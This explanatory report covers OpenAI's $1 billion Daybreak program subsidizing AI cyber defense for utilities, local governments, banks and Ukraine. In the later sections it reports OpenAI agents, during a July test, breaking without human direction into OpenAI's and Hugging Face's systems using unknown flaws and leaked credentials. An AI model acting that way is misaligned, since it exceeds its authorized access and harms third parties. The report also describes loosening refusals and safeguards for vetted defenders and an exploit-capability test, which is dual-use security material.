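# OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak for Frontline Defenders program

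## What OpenAI announced in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a program it valued at $1 billion. The program subsidizes the use of OpenAI's AI models for cyber defense at organizations that run essential services but have small security budgets. It began in the United States with water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, and community banks. On 23 September, OpenAI also offered access to the Ukrainian government. The program is named after Daybreak, a restricted service OpenAI launched in May for defenders who can prove their identity and do authorized security work.

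Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, announced the program at a summit at the company's headquarters. The audience was 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. The expected guests included the chief information security officers of Fortune 100 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026). The $1 billion was not for these officers, who control some of the largest security budgets in the country. Brockman said he had spent the past couple of weeks talking to security chiefs, and that the typical one thought outages of critical infrastructure might become "just a way of life". He gave the example of a city without water for a week, according to The Register's report, as excerpted by Autobound.

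### What the pledge covers

OpenAI's written announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), has three parts. The first is a $1 billion worldwide commitment to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. The second, Daybreak for America, groups the company's US work under one name and includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information among state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. The third is work by OpenAI's partners, who are building its cyber models into more than 35 security products and services for enterprise customers.

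OpenAI gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and the maintainers of open-source software, the freely shared code on which much other software depends. It also leaves room for other organizations with limited security resources. OpenAI doesn't name hospitals in the priority list, but it mentions health systems later in the announcement. Recipients can use Daybreak to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, find and confirm flaws, rank them by risk, and write and test fixes.

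OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027, or roughly $5.5 million a day. Its previous offer to infrastructure defenders, made after attacks on US water systems in the summer, gave the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the new figure is a thousand times the old one.

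OpenAI is giving the $1 billion as credits, which are prepaid or free use of its own products, not as cash. AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and credits cover those charges. A water utility cannot use them to hire an engineer or replace an old pump controller. Anthropic, a rival AI company, started its own cyber-defense program, Project Glasswing, in April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) records a commitment of up to $100 million in credits and cash donations of $4 million to open-source organizations. Anthropic also said that once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. OpenAI named no list price for its $1 billion, so outsiders cannot tell how large a discount the figure represents, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community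 banks* objected.

It is also unclear how much of the $1 billion is credit. OpenAI's announcement first spreads the sum across access, training, technical support and partnerships, but later commits "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access". The banner on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reads "$1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders", and Help Net Security described the whole amount as credit for OpenAI's own products. On that reading, training and hands-on help are additional to the $1 billion, in an amount OpenAI has not disclosed, which matters to a utility with no one to operate the tools.

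### Flaws, fixes and the computers that run pumps

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. Most software has bugs and most bugs do no harm, but a few let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. One of Anthropic's examples had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security and used in many firewalls, for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could crash it remotely. A flaw like this one, which the software's own developers don't know about, is called a zero-day. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that turns a vulnerability into an attack.

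A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects a computer only once somebody has installed it there, so security people speak of remediation, meaning all the work of removing a flaw or blocking its use. Sometimes the patch has to wait, or never comes. For systems that an operator cannot patch without interrupting an essential service, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August, recommends "compensating controls", which are other protections around the flaw. One example is taking a vulnerable device off the public internet.

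Such systems are common in the organizations that OpenAI wants to reach. A water company has ordinary information technology (IT) for email, billing and customer records. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Much of the OT consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that each run one physical process. A PLC at a pumping station reads the water level from a sensor, compares it with a set value and switches the pump on or off. It does this continuously, often for many years. If a bad update makes a PLC fail, the water may stop. Tatyana Bolton, cybersecurity lead at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, told The Register that the OT field has old technology, a shortage of engineers and a strong aversion to automated changes and rapid patching. She still welcomed OpenAI's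 attention to OT and called the use of AI there inevitable.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can read large bodies of code and reason about how the parts interact, and in April Anthropic judged that they could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers can use this skill as well as defenders. In an AI-enabled attack, a model does a material part of the work, from writing the code to running the intrusion. A company that sells a frontier model therefore has to decide whom to trust with it, a problem that arose before the question of subsidies.

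### From trusted access to the pledge

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that gave wider cyber capabilities to users it had reason to trust. The pilot coincided with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Blocking every such request hinders honest defenders, so OpenAI proposed to consider who was asking. It also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

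Anthropic moved next, and on a larger scale. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave a restricted group the use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally. The group included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. When OpenAI launched Daybreak a month later, the press treated it as a reply, as in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026). Anthropic later estimated that, for most of the partners it was adding to Glasswing, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people, so a single repair to that code can protect a great many users. OpenAI's September pledge goes mainly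 to the users themselves, such as local utilities and banks that run other companies' software and have to keep it safe on site.

Daybreak's partners at its launch in May included large companies such as Cisco, Oracle, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the service into two levels of access (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue provides OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialized cyber models to approved organizations. By early September, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, including cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement.

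Events over the summer drew attention to small operators. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI pledges US$1bn to protect critical infrastructure with frontier AI capabilities* (2026) links July's attacks on US water systems to suspected Iranian hackers. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter warning that defenders had only a limited time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed. The letter asked frontier AI companies for "significant funding, training, and hands-on support" for poorly resourced defenders, but Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the signatories made no commitments of their own and set no deadlines. One week later, OpenAI announced its own $1 billion commitment, with a time limit.

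On the same day, 3 September, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, a model it rates "Critical" for cyber capability. The company was still under scrutiny because one of its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during a test in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, reported the pledge in this context and added that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 10 September, OpenAI also offered Daybreak Blue to every verified US government body at half the commercial price.

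### The extension to Ukraine

OpenAI had said it would take the program to partner countries within weeks. On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, announced that the Ukrainian government would get access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. OpenAI is working with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that the access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models.

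Ukraine already has capable cyber defenders. Its national incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, and its defenders have been preparing since Russian military hackers shut down part of the power supply in 2015. Kushneruk wanted to use the tools to respond to incidents, sort threats, take inventory of systems, analyze code and confirm vulnerabilities. He said people responding to an incident have to pick the few important entries out of thousands of log records, and the aim was to make them faster, not to replace them. Many small American utilities lack the skilled staff needed to use the tools this way.

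*OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens to support the Ukrainian agreement. This seems to be the worldwide commitment of 3 September, not a second billion for Ukraine alone. Ukraine's share of the total is unknown.

### Four views and four questions

OpenAI argues that AI-enabled attacks will spread within months and that defenders have until then, a period it calls the "defender's window", to find and close the gaps in their systems. On the operators' side, the argument is that water, power and local banking cannot pay for this defense themselves and need outside help. Axios and The Next Web both reported a more doubtful view, that these organizations lack people and basic safeguards more than software, so a better scanner leaves a rural water authority with "the same two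 engineers". The harshest criticism is that OpenAI is adding to the danger it offers to reduce, because it builds and sells increasingly capable cyber models while failing to control its own.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including whether AI-enabled attacks are about to become far more common and whether tools like Daybreak would have helped the water systems that attackers hit in July. It is also about whether anyone fixes the flaws that AI models find, what $1 billion in credits buys, and how much of it defenders have used.

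## How a defender gets access, training and support

A small utility that wants to use Daybreak under the program needs credits from OpenAI to pay for the models and permission to use them for security work with fewer refusals. OpenAI has a separate form for each.

### Who can apply

Defenders can request funding through OpenAI's form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which is meant for critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Applicants describe what they protect and how credits would help them find, rank and fix flaws. OpenAI does not guarantee applicants eligibility, funding or a particular timeline. In its September announcement, OpenAI also invites state and local governments and "supporting organizations". The announcement sets no limit on an applicant's size or budget and gives no amount per recipient.

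Defenders get permission through Trusted Access, the scheme OpenAI began piloting in February. Individuals apply on a web page, companies apply from inside OpenAI's products, and governments use a separate form. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. One approval covers ChatGPT with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

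OpenAI asks for approval only for work outside the Daybreak plugin for Codex, so a team can apparently start using the plugin before it has approval. The plugin scans code, investigates findings from other security tools and prepares patches for a person to review.

### Proving identity and authority

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, after an organization applies, Persona, an identity-verification company, emails its contact person and asks them to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then does its own review and may ask about the organization's security skills and planned work. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A town water department mainly protects itself, so it would do poorly on that criterion unless OpenAI gives weight to the priorities it announced in September.

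After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for named people or for a particular API project, and someone using Codex has to switch it on again before making a request. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model to build a local demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. With Daybreak on, the model may write the demonstration and check that a patched copy resists it, whereas with standard safeguards it may decline and offer to build a detector. Once the setup works, OpenAI wants the team to start with one narrow task and to name the person who runs it and the person who reviews the results.

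These published steps establish who the customer is, but they don't check whether the customer has the right to test a given system, which is harder to establish. OpenAI relies instead on legal attestations, monitoring and restrictions on use. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

They also may not use it to serve outside clients. This rule affects the many small organizations that rely on a contractor to manage their computers. For example, a firm that looks after a dozen rural utilities can't get approval for itself and then sell Daybreak scans to them. OpenAI directs such firms to its partner program.

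Individuals face stricter account rules. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

### The August loss of access

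Around 19 August 2026, some people who had passed these checks lost their approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users described losing Daybreak Blue without warning, one of them a day after getting it and another after more than a month. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf blamed a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify their identity again. Several tried but failed, and some could no longer start the process after three failed attempts. One user wrote that support staff had confirmed the fault was OpenAI's but said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

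SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a secondhand account, adds that five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access, and that OpenAI told one of them "this was an issue on our end". On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI writes that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and it apologizes. This wording suggests, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright, that the faulty process had approved people it should have rejected, which would explain why some of them failed the second time. The users in the thread did not name their countries, so their posts don't show whether location played a part.

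The company says the fault affected individual Blue accounts. Organizations go through a different process, so a utility approved as an organization probably avoided the problem. It could well have affected a volunteer who maintains open-source software alone and who is also on OpenAI's priority list.

### What Blue and Red allow

Daybreak's two levels correspond to two ways an OpenAI model can refuse a request. System-level safeguards screen requests for signs of misuse and can block them before the model finishes an answer. The model's training also leads it to decline certain tasks no matter who asks. Both mechanisms also lead to refusals for honest defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

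Blue removes most of the screening but doesn't change the model's training. OpenAI recommends it for sorting and ranking vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red adds models trained for work that closely resembles an attack, such as exploiting a flaw to prove that it can be exploited. The first model OpenAI released under the Red name was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding unknown flaws and linking several flaws into one attack.

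OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, including ones for bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the requested Mac program, which gets around the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. A tester might need such a program to show what a thief could take from a stolen session, but a thief could also use it.

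OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measures willingness to help more than skill. In tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding serious new ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue scored higher on a test that also graded the written report, and it did best on a harder exploit task with a standard step limit. Most small utilities need someone to read a firewall configuration and explain what is wrong with it, and Blue seems to be enough for that.

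Blue's drawback is that it lags behind OpenAI's releases. The table shows the position in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's help pages. "Standard" means all the usual safeguards apply, and "reduced" means fewer refusals.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, with an exception for Blue users in organizations that also have Red | Reduced |
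| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after a separate approval |

A utility with Blue access can use GPT-6.2 Astra if its account includes the model, but it gets the same refusals as any other customer. To get fewer refusals, it must use GPT-6 Sol or an older model. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Red takes more work to set up because it requires separate approval and a single sign-on system for staff accounts. By default, organizations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also list the internet addresses they will connect from in advance.

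Even Red doesn't remove every safeguard, and neither level changes how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. An organization that wants OpenAI to retain nothing must arrange that separately before it uploads sensitive material, such as a map of a utility's control network.

### An illustrative case: one utility, one firewall, one old script

The invented case below shows which work the model does and which the staff do. It follows OpenAI's outline of its help after the summer's water attacks, when teams reviewed code and configurations, confirmed findings, developed patches and checked the fixes while the water kept running. In this case, OpenAI has approved a utility for Blue that serves 8,000 people and has one IT employee and two pump operators.

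The IT employee exports the settings of the firewall that separates the office from the pumping stations. She also finds a script that a contractor wrote in 2009, which copies tank levels from the PLCs to an office computer and lets a supervisor change the level at which a pump starts. She removes the passwords and gives Codex copies of both files. She does not connect Codex to the live equipment, because OpenAI advises customers to run security work away from sensitive production systems. The model reviews only the files she gives it, so it would miss a cellular modem that someone had fitted to a pump station without recording it.

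The model reviews both files in a few minutes and lists eleven possible problems. Two look serious. A firewall rule seems to let anyone on the internet reach the port used to reprogram a PLC, and the script accepts a new pump level from any office computer without a password. The employee has to read the list and ask about anything she doesn't understand.

The findings still need to be validated, because so far the model has only read text. The rule might be inactive, or another device might block the traffic, so the employee tells the operators what she is about to do, then checks from an outside connection whether the port responds. The script is easier to test safely because the model can build a simulated PLC and run a copy of the script against it. This test shows that a request without a password changes the level. The employee confirms that the copy matches the version in service.

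**Ranking.** The model ranks the firewall rule first because an attacker could use it from anywhere. An operator adds two facts that are in neither file. This station fills the only tank on the east side of town, and the tank holds nine hours of water. The staff decide to deal with the rule that week and the script the next.

**Fixing and testing.** The model drafts a firewall rule that closes the port to everyone except staff on an encrypted connection. It also rewrites the script to require a login and tests it on the simulated PLC. The simulation can't show everything about the firewall, so the employee phones the pump supplier and learns that he uses the same port for remote maintenance. She arranges another way for him to connect. Then she saves the old settings and schedules the change for an hour when the tank is full, with an operator at the station ready to run the pump by hand.

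After the change, she repeats the outside test, and the port no longer responds. The model compares the logs from before and after and finds no missing readings. The operator watches the pump complete a full start-stop cycle and checks that the alarm still reaches the on-call phone.

The new firewall rule is a compensating control and does not make the PLC itself any safer. If the PLC's built-in software has a flaw, only the manufacturer can supply a patch. The model did most of the reading and drafting, but the staff still had to find the old script, phone the supplier and stand by the pump.

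### The pilot with MS-ISAC

Direct access suits an organization that has someone like this employee and can spare her for a few days. In StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, said that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, with little time for anything beyond daily tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that access is only useful to people with the training and support to use it, and its main way of providing both is the pilot with MS-ISAC.

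The pilot gives a first group of public bodies and water systems access to Daybreak, along with guided training and hands-on help. Participants learn to confirm and rank findings and coordinate repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026) says the group will include organizations of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience, and will tie the work to the CIS Critical Security Controls, its list of basic protective measures. CIS also plans to publish guidance and lessons for organizations outside the group. These may be the most valuable part of the pilot, because MS-ISAC has thousands of members, including utilities, public hospitals and schools, and has had less federal money to serve them since last year.

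CIS presents the pilot as an experiment. Its chief technology and innovation officer, Brian Calkin, said it would "help us understand how AI can help organizations make smarter decisions". The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If it began in September, it would end in March 2027, which is also OpenAI's target for using the $1 billion. Most recipients would then have spent their credits before the pilot's final recommendations were available, though CIS could publish some guidance earlier.

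Neither organization stated in its announcement how many participants the pilot has, how they were chosen or how much help each will get. OpenAI also reported that its "second gathering of utility companies", held the week of the announcement, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population. Those figures don't measure the size of the pilot, because attending the gathering did not make a utility part of it.

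Hospitals have a looser arrangement. Cybersecurity Dive reported that defenders in health care would also work with OpenAI. The sector's counterpart to MS-ISAC is the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, said subsidized access could bring essential security to the "last mile".

### Partner products and services

The third route requires the least work from a customer's own staff. It is the Daybreak Defense Network, OpenAI's name for the 35-plus partner offerings in the September announcement. OpenAI had widened its partner program on 10 August (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

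OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* names 20 partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, and describes two kinds of offering. In a product integration, the model works inside a tool the customer already has, such as a program that ranks security alerts, and the customer sees only selected results. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and deliver the outcome to the customer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the offerings cover application security, security operations and the protection of AI systems themselves.

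A managed service could suit the one-employee utility better than its own login, because it provides the staff the utility lacks as well as the model. But OpenAI describes the network as a way to reach "the enterprise", and most of the firms on its list usually serve large companies. It is also unclear whether a utility can spend its credits with a partner. According to the credits form, applying does not guarantee "partner services", which implies that some applicants may receive them, but OpenAI has not published terms.

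Open-source maintainers have their own channel, Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the model's findings and help test patches, and the maintainers decide what goes into their software. OpenAI set it up this way so that small volunteer teams would not be overwhelmed by unconfirmed reports.

### The Defense Factory

In the week of the pledge, OpenAI also published a design for organizations that want to do this work continuously. A "Defense Factory" is a system in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using other software, look for flaws and prepare repairs around the clock. It grew out of an emergency effort at OpenAI itself, which involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* divides the work into five stages:

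1. **Inventory.** Agents combine cloud records, software settings and staff lists into one map of what the organization runs, which parts face the internet and who is responsible for each.
2. **Discovery.** Agents scan the code and explore paths an attacker might take. They add the results to any reports the organization already has.
3. **Dynamic validation.** Agents run the software in an isolated copy and try to reproduce each suspected flaw. Reading the code is not enough to count a flaw as confirmed.
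4. **Ownership assignment.** Agents match each confirmed flaw to a named person or team and file it in the organization's task system.
5. **Verified remediation.** Agents write a fix and test it. People review it and authorize its release, and a further test then checks the repaired system in live use.

Every stage adds to a shared file of notes about the system, so that the next round can concentrate on what has changed.

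OpenAI's experience shows why the middle stages are there. Its agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. They reproduced only 19.5% in running software, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish false alarms from tests that failed for other reasons, such as a missing component. OpenAI puts the false positive rate after validation at 0.81%. A team that skips validation could spend much of its time on problems that don't exist. OpenAI also found that engineers had accepted some patches into the code without the fix reaching every machine, which is the problem the last stage addresses.

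These results come from a company that writes much of its own software and employs many engineers. The six-week plan in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* gives some idea of the work required. It has five parallel strands, led by an executive sponsor and a delivery lead and shared among security, application and platform teams. The playbook also advises leaders to pause less important projects to free up people. At a small utility, one person would fill nearly all of these roles. Such a utility also buys most of its control software from manufacturers and usually has no source code for an agent to scan or repair.

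A utility of any size can still use parts of the design. It can list its equipment, confirm a finding before acting on it and test again after a repair, as happened with one firewall in the invented case. OpenAI suggests starting with a single workflow.

### Ukraine and other countries

Ukraine gets its access through an agreement with its government, so a Ukrainian power company may not have to go through the American application process itself. In September, consul general Dmytro Kushneruk listed uses, from sorting threats to analyzing code, that are close to OpenAI's description of Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the BBC named, is also available through Blue, although this doesn't rule out access to the specialized models. Ukraine already has the trained staff that many small American utilities lack, so good results there would not show that the program works for organizations without a security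 team.

At the announcement, OpenAI's Sasha Baker said the company felt "urgency" about reaching similar agreements with other governments and industries, Johnson reported. Some European defenders were using OpenAI's cyber models before the Ukrainian deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine*, lists users in France, Germany and Poland, along with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA used the models to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and OpenAI says all of them have since been fixed.

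## OpenAI's case for acting within months

OpenAI was making the argument for the pledge months before it announced the money. Sasha Baker, who was acting under secretary of defense for policy before she joined the company, signed an early version in April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fullest version is Brockman's *The Defender’s Window*, an essay he posted on his personal blog on 16 August. Together with the open letter of 27 August and the September announcement, these texts make an argument in five steps:

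1. Models that can attack computer systems are spreading around the world, so AI-enabled attacks will soon be far more common.
2. The same models let defenders find and fix flaws that have built up over many years.
3. Poorly funded operators of essential services have the widest gap between what they must protect and what they can afford.
4. Cost and restricted access keep these operators from using the models.
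5. Subsidized access now will therefore do more good than help that comes later.

### Why open-weight models matter

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its cyber models on its own servers, so it can monitor customers' requests. OpenAI explained in April that if the risk rises, it can block more requests, lower a customer's quota, require a new identity check or remove access.

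None of this works on an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and can't recall them afterwards. A criminal group with enough hardware can run a private copy, where nobody screens the requests and there is no account to close. It can also retrain the copy to refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI limited its advanced cyber capabilities to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. But Brockman wrote that models anyone can download now trail the best models in cyber skills by "only a few months". He expected another downloadable model, due at the end of August, to speed up the threat significantly. He didn't name it, but he linked to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. On this view, restricting access to OpenAI's models can only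 delay attackers.

OpenAI also argued in its April plan that even mid-tier models already give criminals a meaningful advantage in work such as phishing, scouting networks and writing malware.

Brockman treats the July break-in at Hugging Face as a preview of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do. Without human direction, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's by combining previously unknown flaws with account credentials leaked online. Someone with an equally capable open-weight model could do the same on purpose. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. That admission makes his account of what the models can do more credible, though critics use the same incident against OpenAI.

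The timescale has support from outside the industry. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about the effect of new AI models on cyberattack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). The five governments do not sell AI models, but their warning is also a forecast.

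### The defender's window

In its September announcement, OpenAI describes the defender's window as a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps before attackers use them. On its Defense Factory page, OpenAI defines the window more exactly, as the head start that defenders with frontier models have over attackers with open-weight models. The window lasts from when a frontier model gains a skill until an open-weight model catches up.

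Suppose that in September a frontier model becomes able to find a kind of flaw in old firewall software, and that open-weight models are four months behind. From January, attackers can run the same search. A defender who starts in September has four months to find the flaw, confirm it, get a patch and install it, while one who starts in December has a month.

The argument therefore depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers can find them. The attackers' new skill is useless against a system whose flaws are already fixed. If a repair comes later, someone may already have used the flaw, and staff must also work out whether an intruder is inside. A utility that uses no frontier model gets no head start, however far ahead those models are.

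The window has no single closing date because frontier models keep gaining new skills, and open-weight models take time to match each one. It narrows only if open-weight models catch up faster than before. Brockman gives no estimate more precise than "a few months". If he is right, open-weight models would match the skills frontier models had in September before the six-month program ends, so how early recipients use their credits matters as well as whether they use them all.

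OpenAI also claims that defenders have a second advantage because they can give a model direct access to their own code. This helps a bank that writes its own software much more than a water utility that runs other companies' code. The utility has to rely mainly on the head start.

### Using the same skill for repair

Brockman tested the defensive half of the argument on his own website, a simple set of fixed pages. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, working through a publicly available OpenAI product, to assess the site's security. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. For example, nothing prevented an attacker from sending emails that appeared to come from him. He thought many of the issues were probably harmless alone but could imagine an attacker combining them.

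He then told the model to fix them. Over about an hour, it changed the settings in his browser, removed an insecure piece of code and moved the site to another host. Brockman, a software engineer by background, wrote that he would not have known offhand how to configure many of these settings correctly. A small organization might gain even more from this kind of expertise.

His site was an easy case, though, because it had one owner who could approve every change immediately, and a failed change would not have cut off anyone's water. OpenAI's example from a larger system is its own emergency security effort. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but they had hundreds of colleagues to help them.

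Brockman also argues that AI may change the economics of security in defenders' favor in the long run. OpenAI is training models to write code with fewer flaws than human-written code. He also expects models to make formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) practical, though it has so far taken too much human labor for most software. In remarks reported by Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*, he asked whether defenders could spend "10 times as much compute" as anyone else on securing software.

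If he is right, the danger will be greatest during the transition, when attackers have capable models but the world still runs on old code. The organizations slowest to replace that code will be exposed the longest.

### Why small operators, and why now

OpenAI's September announcement presents the program as "starting where the gap is greatest". A large bank can pay for frontier models and hire people to run them. A rural water system has old equipment, few staff and little money, and its failure can leave a town without water. On this reasoning, a dollar of access should help the water system more, because the bank would have bought access anyway.

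Price is one obstacle, since a thorough review of a large system uses many tokens. Restricted access is another, because even defenders who can pay may meet the refusals that Daybreak is meant to reduce. In April, OpenAI argued against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners. Baker told CNN, in an interview carried by Egypt Independent, that OpenAI did not think it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools".

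The April plan also complicates the argument, because OpenAI wrote in it that many smaller hospitals, water utilities and municipalities "lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models directly". OpenAI proposed to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers, industry organizations and programs supported by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gave priority to companies that protect thousands or millions of other users, and among industries it put finance first.

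In September, OpenAI offered credits directly to the small operators. The MS-ISAC pilot and the partner products still follow the April approach, but a utility that receives only credits has the problem OpenAI identified in April. The argument is therefore strongest if cost and access are two of several obstacles and OpenAI's training and support address the others.

The case for helping now is that defenders' head start is temporary. Credits that arrive in 2028 could still help a utility find flaws, but by then attackers would have had a year or more to look for the same ones. Baker said the company was "really rushing" to reach infrastructure operators and governments because "bad guys" would try to use the tools as they spread.

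### The open letter of 27 August

OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on its website eleven days after Brockman's essay. The signatories agree on three principles: current security will not be enough, more defenders need AI with cyber skills, and the response must be collective and global. They then address four groups.

| Group | What the signatories ask of it |
|---|---|
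| Every organization | Make cyber defense an immediate priority for leaders. Fix the most dangerous weaknesses, check the repairs without disrupting essential services, and raise standards for what it buys and builds. Use cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems. |
| Cybersecurity companies and technology partners | Test defenses continuously against frontier models. Give infrastructure operators usable tools and hands-on help, work with equipment makers on patches, and share information about threats. |
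| Governments | Fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. Expand trusted access programs faster, coordinate the response to incidents, and impose costs on attackers. |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide responsible access to models, significant funding, training and hands-on support. Make AI agents traceable, invest in authorized testing and verified fixes, and share threat assessments. |

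The signatories write that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", because no single company should control the future. They include Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and was the victim of July's break-in. They treat the spread of capable models as a fact to prepare for, so all the letter's demands concern defense. They do not ask anyone to stop publishing open-weight models or to slow the development of cyber skills.

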